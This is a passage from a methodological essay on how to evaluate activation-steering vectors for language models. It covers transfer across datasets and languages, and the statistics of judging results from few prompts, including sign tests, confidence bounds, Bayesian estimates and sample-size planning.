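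The two high correlations are inflated because all the vectors in a column share the same test questions and the same unsteered answers. If the unsteered model happened to mention the cue unusually rarely on those questions, every vector's effect would look larger. When the researchers instead measured the setting's own vector on one half of the questions and the transferred vectors on the other half, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. Part of that drop comes from the smaller samples. After correcting for this, the results are compatible with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for cues is very imprecise. The result for datasets looks more reliable, but it probably depends heavily on the one large effect, on MMLU, because most of the others are near zero.

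The researchers also chose a separate layer for each setting, anywhere from layer 3 to layer 41 in Gemma-3 12B, so their comparison of datasets doesn't separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of the layer. The grid suggests that layers aren't the whole explanation, since the researchers kept each vector at its own layer when they tested it in another setting, and the effects in a column still agreed.

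Vectors that work in the same setting don't have to resemble each other. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector from BBH is almost at a right angle to the one from MMLU (a cosine similarity of 0.04), yet both increased mentions on MMLU. Either several directions lead to this behaviour, or many kinds of disturbance change the model's answers to MMLU questions. A comparison with random directions could reveal whether the second explanation is right.

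The same rise in score may also reflect different changes in different settings. The researchers counted a cue as hidden when the model chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue. On MMLU, steering reduced the share of cued answers with a hidden cue from 31% to 5%, as a faithfulness vector should. On GPQA, that share fell only from 39% to 37%, although the model mentioned cues more often. Most of the extra mentions came on questions where the model hadn't chosen the cued answer, so they may not have made its reasoning more faithful.

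### New languages

A broader comparison of methods comes from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and further training as baselines, on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The aim is to make answers express a given concept. GPT-4o mini scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

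$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction gets a zero.

The language test uses the same prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Yang and colleagues choose one strength for each method on English prompts and keep it fixed. In each language $\ell$, they subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score to get the gain $\Delta O_\ell$. Retention is the average gain in the other four languages, divided by the gain in English:

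$$\text{retention} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta O_{\text{zh}} + \Delta O_{\text{ko}} + \Delta O_{\text{it}} + \Delta O_{\text{es}}\right)}{\Delta O_{\text{en}}}$$

They calculate it only for methods that gain at least 0.1 in English, because dividing by a very small gain would make the ratio unstable. On Gemma-2-2B this excludes 10 of the 23 methods, so the results describe methods that already worked in English. The nine activation-steering methods that remain had retentions from 0.43 to 0.92, compared with 1.00 for a prompt that a language model had written for the purpose. Some examples, with the English value first and the average of the other languages second:

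| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Learned direction with a strength that adapts to each token (A-PSR) | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Intervention generated by a trained network (FLAS) | 1.06, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.28 | 0.43 |

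DiffMean uses essentially the same recipe as the contrastive vectors in earlier sections. It added as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but reduced relevance and fluency by more than twice as much. An experimenter who scored only the concept would therefore conclude that DiffMean transfers perfectly. Seven of the nine activation-steering methods kept over 90% of their gain in concept expression. Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for seven of the nine, and fluency also fell more for seven. FLAS was an exception because it lost more than half of its gain in concept expression.

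Retention divides by the effect in the original setting, so it doesn't show whether the vector or the language is responsible for a loss. Relative steerability divides by the effect of a vector made for the new setting. A model with 2 billion parameters may be easier to disrupt in Korean than in English, whichever vector you use. Averaging over four languages can also hide a failure in one of them.

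Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, extracted vectors in all six languages they tested (English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German), using four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each language they computed vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm, usually from 500 figurative examples and 500 plain photo captions, except that they had no suitable data for sarcasm in Spanish or German. They then gave the model other captions, usually 500 per test, asked it only to continue the sentence, and had a language model judge whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

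Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech, a vector from another language raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. The rate rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations, fell significantly in 6 and did not change significantly in the other 169. The combinations are not independent tests, because many of them use the same vectors and captions. They also cover only six languages, five of them Indo-European.

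How well a language works as a source of steering vectors is a poor predictor of how well it works as a target. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, but vectors from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by an average of 0.6. German showed the opposite pattern, with an average gain of 6.7 points as a source and 19.4 as a target. On German captions, German vectors raised the rate by 12.4 points, less than the vectors from any of the other five languages. A vector made for a setting is therefore not always the best one available, and relative steerability can exceed 1.

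The failed transfer to Bengali in Qwen3-8B doesn't show much about the vectors, because Bengali's own vectors hardly worked there either, raising the rate from 1.1% to 2.9%. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for the figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced it in only 20.8% of outputs, compared with 61.1% for Ministral-3-8B. Vectors from other languages did work in Bengali in Ministral, with gains of 4.4 to 8.7 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gain in a language depends partly on how readily the model produces that figure of speech there. That can't fully explain the Qwen3-8B result, because 20.8% is still far above any rate that steering achieved. The automatic judge was also less accurate in Bengali than in the other languages, so some of the weak result may be measurement error.

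The effect also depended on the figure of speech. Vectors from other languages raised metaphor by an average of 17.2 points. They raised sarcasm, which there is little reason to use in a photo caption, by an average of only 1.0 point from 1.3% without steering.

To find out what was transferring, Liu and colleagues steered with the average of the other languages' vectors. This average matched or beat the target language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. When they removed the shared part from the target language's own vector, the remainder did worse than the full vector in all 24. The shared part may not be specific to one figure of speech. In a smaller test in English and Chinese, steering with averaged vectors for other figures of speech also increased the intended one. Since the vectors contrast figurative writing with photo captions, some of what transfers could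 be a general shift away from caption style. As in SteerScope, the steered text was less coherent on average.

### More settings or more prompts

Adding prompts of one kind makes the estimate more precise only for that kind. For Gemma-3 12B, the effect on MMLU was +26 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about ±7 from 160 questions. Ten times as many questions would narrow the interval to about ±2, but the experimenter still couldn't tell from the MMLU results that the effects on BBH and GPQA were only +10 and +6. Spreading the same 160 questions over all three datasets would have made the MMLU estimate less precise but given the experimenter a fair chance of noticing the difference. Because the test setting seems to matter more than the source of the vector, the most useful settings to add are those where the vector is meant to be used.

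A failed transfer needs more checking than a successful one, because the new setting may not have allowed an effect. If the unsteered model nearly always shows the behaviour already, steering can't add much. If a vector extracted in the new setting also fails, the original vector is unlikely to have failed because it was too narrow. And if the model can't produce the behaviour when asked directly, steering may not be able to produce it either. On GPQA there was plenty of room for an increase, and the effect was small mainly because steering removed so many of the mentions the model was already making.

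A null result is evidence against a claim that steering works in a setting, even when that setting leaves no room for an effect. Steering won't get Qwen3-8B to write many Bengali metaphors, for example, whatever the reason. But the null result doesn't show that the vector works only on the kind of prompt it came from.

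## What does success on three prompts out of three show?

Success on three prompts out of three shows that steering can help on some prompts, but it doesn't rule out that steering fails on most of them. Even if the three prompts are a random sample, the share of prompts on which steering helps could be as low as 37%, at one-sided 95% confidence. A vector that helps on two thirds of prompts and hurts on the rest would still succeed on all three about 30% of the time.

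These figures assume that the prompts are independent random draws from the prompt population, and that the experimenter fixed every setting beforehand and would have reported 2/3 just as readily. If these conditions don't hold, 3/3 is weaker evidence.

### The sign test

The sign test is the simplest way to judge a count of successes, and it uses only the direction of each effect. Let $\theta$ be the share of prompts in the population that steering improves. The probability that three independent draws all improve is

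$$P(3/3) = \theta^3$$

If steering is as likely to hurt as to help, $\theta$ is 1/2 and the probability of improvement on all three prompts is 1/8, or 0.125. This is the one-sided p-value. An experimenter who would also have reported three changes for the worse as a finding has to count that outcome too, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. Both values are well above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

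Three successes out of three can't reach significance at the 0.05 level in a sign test, however large the effects are. The test needs at least five out of five for a one-sided claim and six out of six for a two-sided one, as Fries and Maris point out in *What to do if N is two?* (2021). They were writing about neuroscience experiments on monkeys, which typically use two animals, but the same arithmetic applies to prompts.

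The sign test leaves out prompts whose score doesn't change, which can be nearly all of them when the score is yes-or-no. The context-grounding vector described earlier helped on about a tenth of items, so three random items would all improve only about once in a thousand tries. A vector can be useful, then, and still almost never produce a 3/3 result.

### A lower bound on the share that improve

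You can also ask which values of $\theta$ are compatible with a 3/3 result. The usual approach is to exclude any value so low that three successes would have had less than a 5% chance. The lowest value that survives is the solution of $\theta_L^3 = 0.05$:

$$\theta_L = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

For $n$ successes out of $n$, the bound is $0.05^{1/n}$. *The statistical power of three monkeys* (Laurens, 2022) gives the same formula for animals. The bound is a lower limit on $\theta$, not an estimate of it, and the true share may well be much higher. But at this level of confidence, a 3/3 result can't rule out that 63% of prompts fail to improve.

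Doctors face the same problem when an operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends taking $3/n$ as the highest plausible complication rate after $n$ patients, but only when $n$ is greater than 30. With three prompts, this shortcut would give a maximum failure rate of 100%, while the exact figure is 63%.

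The most common formula for error bars errs in the opposite direction. It estimates the standard error of a success rate $\hat\theta$ as $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, which is zero when every prompt succeeds, so the interval around 100% has zero width. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) doesn't help, because every resample of three successes is also three successes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, treating every true success rate as equally likely. Under that assumption, half of all three-question tests are all successes or all failures. The usual "95%" interval has zero width in those tests, so it must miss the true rate at least half of the time. Even with 100 questions, it contained the true rate in only 92.5% of cases.

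Bowyer and colleagues prefer two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one. For 3/3, a two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. The exact method, called Clopper-Pearson, gives 29% to 100%, and they consider it too cautious. (Its lower limit is below 37% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of $\theta$ was before the test. With a uniform prior, where every share from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, three successes give the probability density $4\theta^3$. The expected share is then 80%, and the 5th percentile is $0.05^{1/4}$, or about 47%. The probability that steering helps on more than half of prompts is 15/16.

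The same analysis gives a probability of only 4/7, or 57%, that another three random prompts would all improve, even though its earlier result sounds much better than a p-value of 0.125. An experimenter who gets 3/3 should therefore not be surprised if at least one of three new prompts fails to improve.

With so little data, the answer also depends heavily on the prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) studied events that have not yet occurred in a sample, such as a serious reaction to a new drug. They found that priors statisticians regard as neutral can lead to very different conclusions. For 3/3, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, raises the expected share from 80% to 88% and the 5th percentile from 47% to 56%. More extreme priors of this kind can bring the expected share as close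 to 100% as you like.

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what people already know. For steering, this would usually make a 3/3 result less impressive. Suppose earlier work leads you to expect that a new vector will help on about 65% of prompts, and you are as confident of this as if you had already seen it help on 13 out of 20. Three more successes bring the total to 16 out of 23, which raises the expected share from 65% to only about 70%.

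The table shows how the evidence grows if every prompt succeeds.

| Result | Lower bound on the share that improve (95%, one-sided) | Expected share, uniform prior | 5th percentile, uniform prior | Chance of this result if steering improves 70% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 37% | 80% | 47% | 34% |
| 5 out of 5 | 55% | 86% | 61% | 17% |
| 10 out of 10 | 74% | 92% | 76% | 3% |
| 29 out of 29 | 90% | 97% | 90% | 0.003% |
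| 59 out of 59 | 95% | 98% | 95% | Under one in a billion |

It takes at least five successes out of five to support the claim that steering helps on most prompts, and 29 out of 29 to support the claim that it helps on 90%. If steering fails on one of the three prompts, the lower bound on the share of prompts it helps drops from 37% to 14%. The next section covers the size of the average effect, which needs a separate calculation.

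### How often an unreliable vector gets 3/3

Braun and colleagues measured reversal rates of 29% to 43%. At those rates, an unreliable vector could still pass a test on three random prompts. If 29% of prompts reverse, all three improve with probability $0.71^3$, about 36%. If 43% reverse, the probability is $0.57^3$, about 19%. These probabilities are only illustrative, because the reversal rates come from multiple-choice tests.

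Both figures are probably too low even for those questions, because they treat the average reversal rate as if it applied to every behaviour. An experimenter normally tests three prompts for the same behaviour, and the rate for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%. Imagine that half of all behaviours are at each extreme. The average share of prompts that improve is then 73.5%, and cubing it gives a 40% chance of 3/3. But a test of the reliable kind gets 3/3 about 91% of the time and a test of the unreliable kind 12.5% of the time, so the true chance is 52%. Cubing exaggerates differences, and the reliable behaviours gain more than the unreliable ones lose. If $\theta$ varies symmetrically between behaviours around a mean $m$, with standard deviation $\tau$, the exact chance is

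$$E[\theta^3] = m^3 + 3m\tau^2$$

The second term is never negative, so differences between behaviours always raise the chance above $m^3$. (This also holds when the variation isn't symmetric, though the formula is then less simple.)

This makes a collection of 3/3 results look more reassuring than the average reversal rate would suggest. It also means that a 3/3 result helps tell good vectors from bad ones when they differ this much. In the example, a behaviour that gets 3/3 has an 88% chance of being reliable, up from 50% before the test. Real behaviours mostly lie between the extremes, where three prompts separate them less well.

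A more recent paper, *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), has similar results. It lists the vector with the highest "direction accuracy" for each of seven datasets, with scores from 66% to 77%. If direction accuracy is the share of prompts that moved the intended way, these vectors would succeed on three prompts out of three between 28% and 46% of the time. Choosing the best vector for each dataset inflates the scores, so a typical vector would presumably do worse.

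### What the word "improved" leaves out

A count of improvements ignores the size of each effect, so it doesn't distinguish a consistent vector from an erratic one. Suppose two vectors for candour each have an average effect of +3 on a ten-point scale. The first has effects of +2.5, +3 and +3.5 on three prompts, and the second has +0.2, +3 and +5.8. Both get 3/3. A standard t-test, which uses the sizes and assumes they follow a bell curve, gives a 95% confidence interval of +1.8 to +4.2 for the first vector and −4.0 to +10.0 for the second. Three prompts can therefore give a statistically significant result, but only if their effects are very similar. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average has to be at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three effects. In Braun's measurements, the effects for even the most steerable behaviours had a spread about as large as their average,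 so three prompts would seldom meet that condition.

A unanimous result also tends to exaggerate the average effect. Suppose that effects follow a bell curve with an average of +1 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 31% of prompts get worse. When three random prompts all happen to improve, their average effect is

$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)} = 1 + 2 \times \frac{0.352}{0.691} \approx 2.0$$

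where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. That is twice the true average. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on sample sizes in psychology, makes the same point more generally: when a small study does detect an effect, it is usually because the effect in that sample happened to be considerably larger than the true one.

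A higher score may also come with worse text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, standard steering strengths barely affected about a quarter of prompts. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", meaning that they resist steering, not that steering has the opposite effect on them. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit gap, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic. Someone who raised the strength until all three scores went up could easily get 3/3 from a model that no longer answers the question.

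Random variation can make steering appear to improve answers when it doesn't. If steering has no effect on a prompt and the experimenter compares one steered answer with one unsteered answer, the steered answer scores higher half of the time, ignoring ties. A vector that has no effect on any of the three prompts therefore gets 3/3 in one test out of eight. Steering that slightly lowers scores can also appear to raise them. Suppose that answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and steering lowers the score by 0.5 points on average. A single pair of answers will show an improvement 36% of the time. Comparing the average of 16 steered answers with the average of 16 unsteered answers reduces this to 8%.

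The same noise also hides real improvements. It generally pulls the share of apparent successes towards one half, so a vector that hurts on most prompts looks better than it is, and one that helps on most prompts looks worse. This is a reason to sample many answers per prompt, even when only counting how many prompts improved.

### More answers from the same three prompts

Sampling many answers to each prompt allows a separate significance test on each one, which makes 3/3 a much stronger result. If steering has no effect on any of the prompts, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so all three are positive by chance once in 8,000 times instead of once in eight. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) uses this calculation to argue that psychologists should test each participant thoroughly and treat each one as a replication.

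The extra answers do much less to show how common the effect is. Fries and Maris calculate the lower bound for three animals that each show a significant effect. Allowing for false positives, they get 34%, slightly below the 37% from the simple count. Even if thousands of answers made it virtually certain that steering works on these three prompts, it might still work on only about a third of other prompts. The one-in-8,000 figure is evidence against a different hypothesis, that steering never does anything, which a single well-tested prompt is enough to disprove.

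Ince and colleagues also address the loss of effect size by estimating the share of participants whose effect exceeds each of a range of thresholds, not only the share who show any effect. With a threshold of +1, the first candour vector would succeed on all three prompts and the second on two.

### When three prompts are enough

Three prompts are enough to show that an effect exists. Fries and Maris note that nobody would ask for a large sample before publishing a report of a talking dog. Similarly, one clear and repeatable case would prove that a steering vector can make a model reveal information it otherwise withholds.

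Some sciences have learned a great deal from very few subjects. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, give two examples: Hermann Ebbinghaus, who worked out how memory fades by testing only himself, and vision research, where studies often report two or three observers. According to *When Average is Over*, such researchers often test themselves first, analyse those data alone, and then treat each further participant as a replication. But Smith and Little attribute the success of vision research to precise measurements, strong theories and small differences between observers. In steering research, logits can be measured precisely, but prompts differ widely, and no theory yet predicts which prompts will reverse the effect.

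Laurens argues more directly for using three animals. He assumes that an experiment has one typical outcome and that a minority of animals are outliers. If 90% of animals are typical, accepting the outcome seen in at least two of three gives the right answer 97.2% of the time. Requiring all three to agree gives a wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, but is inconclusive 27% of the time. He therefore thinks that requiring 3/3 is usually a poor rule, and that Fries and Maris undervalue small samples, which can at least rule out freak results.

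His argument works less well for steering, where exceptions are more common. If steering improves 65% of prompts, a majority of three shows the right direction only 72% of the time. Even then, it shows only that steering helps on most prompts. Someone who plans to deploy a vector also needs to know whether it makes things worse for 5% of users or 35%, which three prompts can't show.

Three prompts are more useful for detecting a problem than for confirming that steering works. If steering helps on 90% of prompts, there is less than a 3% chance that two or more out of three will fail, so success on only one of three is a good reason to rework the vector before testing it further. A single failure also refutes the claim that steering works on every prompt, if repeated sampling confirms it. Three successes are much weaker evidence for that claim, because three random prompts will all succeed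 73% of the time even if steering fails on 10% of prompts.

Three successes out of three in a screening test are a reasonable basis for running a larger test. Neuroscientists have ethical and financial reasons to stop at two or three monkeys, but those reasons hardly apply to prompts. Testing seven more prompts takes little effort, and if they all succeed, the lower bound on the share of prompts that improve doubles from 37% to 74%.

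## How many prompts are enough for a given claim?

If the average effect of steering is as large as its standard deviation across prompts, 10 random prompts will usually reveal it. If the average is only a fifth of the standard deviation, it takes about 200. Showing that steering helps on most prompts takes about 50 prompts if the true share is 70%, and ruling out harm on more than 1% of prompts takes about 300 with no harm on any of them. These numbers are for independent prompts, so near-copies of one question count for much less. Sampling more answers to each prompt can only partly make up for having few prompts.

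### More prompts or more answers

Suppose an experimenter draws $n$ random prompts and generates $m$ pairs of answers to each, where a pair is one steered and one unsteered answer. The measured effect on prompt $i$ is

$$d_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect over the prompt population, $u_i$ is the difference between this prompt's true effect and that average, and $e_i$ is the sampling noise that remains after averaging over the pairs. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variance of $e_i$ is $\sigma^2/m$, which shrinks as the experimenter adds pairs. But $u_i$ is the same in every pair, so its variance stays at $\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the between-prompt spread. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides both variances by $n$:

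$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}$$

If $\tau = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and the budget is 300 pairs, the standard error depends heavily on how the experimenter divides the budget.

| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 prompts, 100 pairs each | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.59 |
| 30 prompts, 10 pairs each | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.22 |
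| 300 prompts, 1 pair each | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

The sampling variance is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of pairs. With three prompts, even an unlimited number of answers couldn't bring the standard error below $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for comparisons between two models on a benchmark. In its example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The paper's formula implies that an unlimited number of answers per question would reduce it only to 6.6.

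The table makes one pair per prompt look best, but that ignores the work of writing and checking prompts. If a new prompt costs as much as $c$ pairs of answers, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use

$$m = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

pairs per prompt. With the values above and a prompt that costs as much as 25 pairs, this gives 10 pairs. One pair per prompt also makes it impossible to tell the between-prompt spread from the sampling noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies how large a benchmark needs to be when a language model does the scoring, uses three runs per item for this reason.

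Setting the model to always output the most likely token removes the sampling noise, but it can increase the spread between prompts. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, every question scores either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. He recommends using the model's probabilities directly where possible. The logit-gap studies do something similar, so their $\sigma$ is zero and only the number of prompts matters.

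The relative size of $\tau$ and $\sigma$ has to be measured. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions from three datasets, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampling five answers per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

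For a right-or-wrong score, the chance that two answers disagree is twice the variance, so these rates correspond to a sampling variance of 0.033 and an additional variance between wordings of 0.053. An estimate of the model's success rate on a question from five answers to one wording would have a variance of $0.053 + 0.033/5$, or 0.060. With one answer to each of five wordings, the variance would be $(0.053 + 0.033)/5$, or 0.017, which is about 3.5 times smaller. These models weren't steered, and the variance of a steering effect could be split differently between sampling and wording.

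Sampling noise isn't always smaller than the variation between prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that when models invented new uses for plastic bottles, sampling noise accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance in 12,000 outputs. A single answer to a creative prompt is a poor measure of that prompt, but single answers to many different prompts can still give a good average.

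### Precision and power for an average gain

In practice you don't know $\tau$ and $\sigma$, so you estimate the error from the measured effects. If $s$ is their standard deviation, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier from the t-distribution. It is large for small samples, because $s$ is itself uncertain. The half-width of the interval, in multiples of $s$, is:

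| Prompts | Half-width, in standard deviations of the measured effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

In the example with 30 prompts and 10 pairs each, the measured effects would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1 + 4/10}$, or 1.18, so the half-width would be about 0.44 points.

Miller uses 1.96 in place of the t multiplier, which is fine for the large benchmarks he considers. With three prompts, 1.96 would give a half-width of 1.13, less than half the correct value. Bowyer and colleagues object to this approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The t multiplier corrects this if the effects roughly follow a bell curve, but it is less dependable when they form two clusters, as they do for some behaviours.

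A separate calculation gives the number of prompts needed to detect an effect. Let $d$ be the standardised effect, meaning the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the measured per-prompt effects. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a good approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{d^2} + 1.92$$

This gives 10 prompts for a standardised effect of 1.0, 34 for 0.5 and 199 for 0.2. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

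In Braun's measurements, the ratio of spread to average effect was 0.8 to 1.3 for the six most steerable behaviours, which suggests that about 8 to 16 prompts are enough. For the whole collection, which pools very different behaviours, the ratio was 1.8 to 5.7, or about 28 to 260 prompts. For the least steerable behaviours, the average effect is so close to zero that no practical number of prompts would reveal it. These measurements used multiple-choice questions, and free text could well need more prompts.

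### Claims about most prompts, rare harm and the best vector

Steering can have a positive average effect while making most answers worse. If it raises the score by 5 on 40% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 60%, the average effect is +1.4. A claim that steering helps on most prompts therefore requires counting the prompts on which the score improves.

A count takes more prompts than an average because it ignores the sizes of the effects. If the effects follow a bell curve and 70% of them are positive, it takes about 31 prompts to show that the average is above zero and about 50 to show that more than half are positive. The table lists the number of prompts each claim needs. The first six rows use 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the last two use the bound for unanimous results from the previous section.

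| Claim | What is assumed | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect is above zero | Standardised effect of 1.0 | 10 |
| The average effect is above zero | Standardised effect of 0.5 | 34 |
| The average effect is above zero | Standardised effect of 0.2 | 199 |
| Steering helps on most prompts | It helps on 90% | 12 |
| Steering helps on most prompts | It helps on 70% | About 50 |
| Steering helps on most prompts | It helps on 65% | About 90 |
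| Steering harms fewer than 5% | No harm in the test | 59 |
| Steering harms fewer than 1% | No harm in the test | 299 |

The last two rows are minimums. If steering harms 0.5% of prompts, a random sample of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing no harmful cases, so the experimenter would usually need a larger sample to confirm that the rate is below 1%.

Counting harm also requires reliable scores for individual prompts. With $\sigma = 2$ and one pair of answers per prompt, steering that truly adds 1 point on every prompt will appear to harm about 31% of them. A sensible approach is to test many prompts with a few pairs each, then resample the ones that look harmed and some of the others, since harm can also go unnoticed by chance.

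*The Instability of Safety* (2025) suggests how many answers to sample per prompt when testing only whether a model refuses a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one sampled answer matched the majority verdict of 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts, and three matched it on 95%. A misclassification rate of 7.5% is tolerable for estimating how often a model refuses, but too high to support a claim about harm on 1% of prompts.

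Harmful answers can also be rare on a single prompt. A steered model might answer a medical question safely 49 times and dangerously once. In that case, the experimenter needs more answers per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that its per-prompt failure rate estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples. But if a failure occurs in 1 of every 50 answers on average, 50 samples still have about a 36% chance of missing it.

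Faghih and colleagues show that changing the claim can reverse which of two models does better on the same data. They compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success over reworded questions. In 53% of the pairs, the model that was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings was less likely to succeed on all five. Two steering vectors could differ in the same way, with one better for a researcher who can try several prompts and the other better for a product that has to work every time.

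Choosing between two vectors requires a separate calculation. If their effects each have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and a correlation of $r$, the difference between them has a variance of $2(1-r)$. Ignoring sampling noise, detecting an average difference of 0.5 then takes 15 prompts if $r$ is 0.8, but 65 if $r$ is zero. Miller recommends testing both models on the same questions because their scores usually correlate, which makes the comparison more precise without adding questions. This may help less with steering vectors, since Braun found that vectors from different kinds of extraction prompt often had different effects on the same question.

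Picking the best of many options is harder still. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt, then resampled the small set of prompts to test how stable the ranking was. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, but the top two each kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A few prompts can therefore be enough to discard a bad vector but too few to identify the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem in ranking prompts instead of models, where the top prompt often changes if the evaluation budget is small.

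### Planning from a pilot

All of these calculations need a value for the between-prompt spread, which usually has to come from a pilot test. Suppose the pilot has $m$ pairs of answers for each prompt. Let $s_w^2$ be the variance of the differences within a prompt, averaged over prompts, and $s_b^2$ the variance of the per-prompt averages. The estimates are

$$\hat\sigma^2 = s_w^2, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = s_b^2 - \frac{s_w^2}{m}$$

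The subtraction is necessary because noise makes the measured effects vary even if the true effects are identical. If the result is negative, researchers usually set $\hat\tau^2$ to zero, but a negative result more likely means that the pilot was too small than that steering has the same effect on every prompt.

For example, a pilot with 20 prompts and 5 pairs each might give $s_w^2 = 4$ and $s_b^2 = 1.8$, so $\hat\tau^2$ is 1.0. If the smallest average effect worth knowing about is half a point and the main test will use 10 pairs per prompt, the effects measured for each prompt will have a variance of $1 + 4/10 = 1.4$. The test then needs $7.85 \times 1.4 / 0.5^2 + 1.92$ prompts, which rounds up to 46. The half point should come from a judgement about what matters. The pilot's average is a bad substitute because people tend to continue with a vector only if its pilot looked good, and such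 pilots exaggerate the effect.

Three prompts are far too few to estimate the standard deviation of the effects. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the value measured on three prompts. Because the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, the right number of prompts could be anywhere from about a quarter of the planned number to 40 times as many. With 10 prompts, the interval narrows to 0.69 to 1.8 times the measured value, and with 30 it narrows to 0.80 to 1.3 times.

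The errors also tend to make the planned test too small. A three-prompt pilot underestimates the variance 63% of the time, and 22% of the time the measured standard deviation is less than half the true one. If an experimenter measures a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2, and wants to detect an effect of 0.5, they will plan for 34 prompts when the test needs 128. With 34 prompts, the chance of detecting the effect is about 29%.

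*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, used five versions of one question to estimate how many times to repeat each version to tell the versions apart reliably. The best estimate was 56 repeats, but resampling the data gave a range from 19 to infinity, because 35% of the resamples showed no measurable difference between the versions.

The tuning prompts can serve as a pilot, which saves the test prompts for the main test. Because the experimenter chose the layer and strength to work well on the tuning prompts, the average effect there will be too high and the spread may be too low, so it is prudent to plan for a somewhat larger spread than the one measured. Using the spread from another model is riskier, since it carried over only moderately between the models Tan and colleagues tested.

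### Prompts that come in groups

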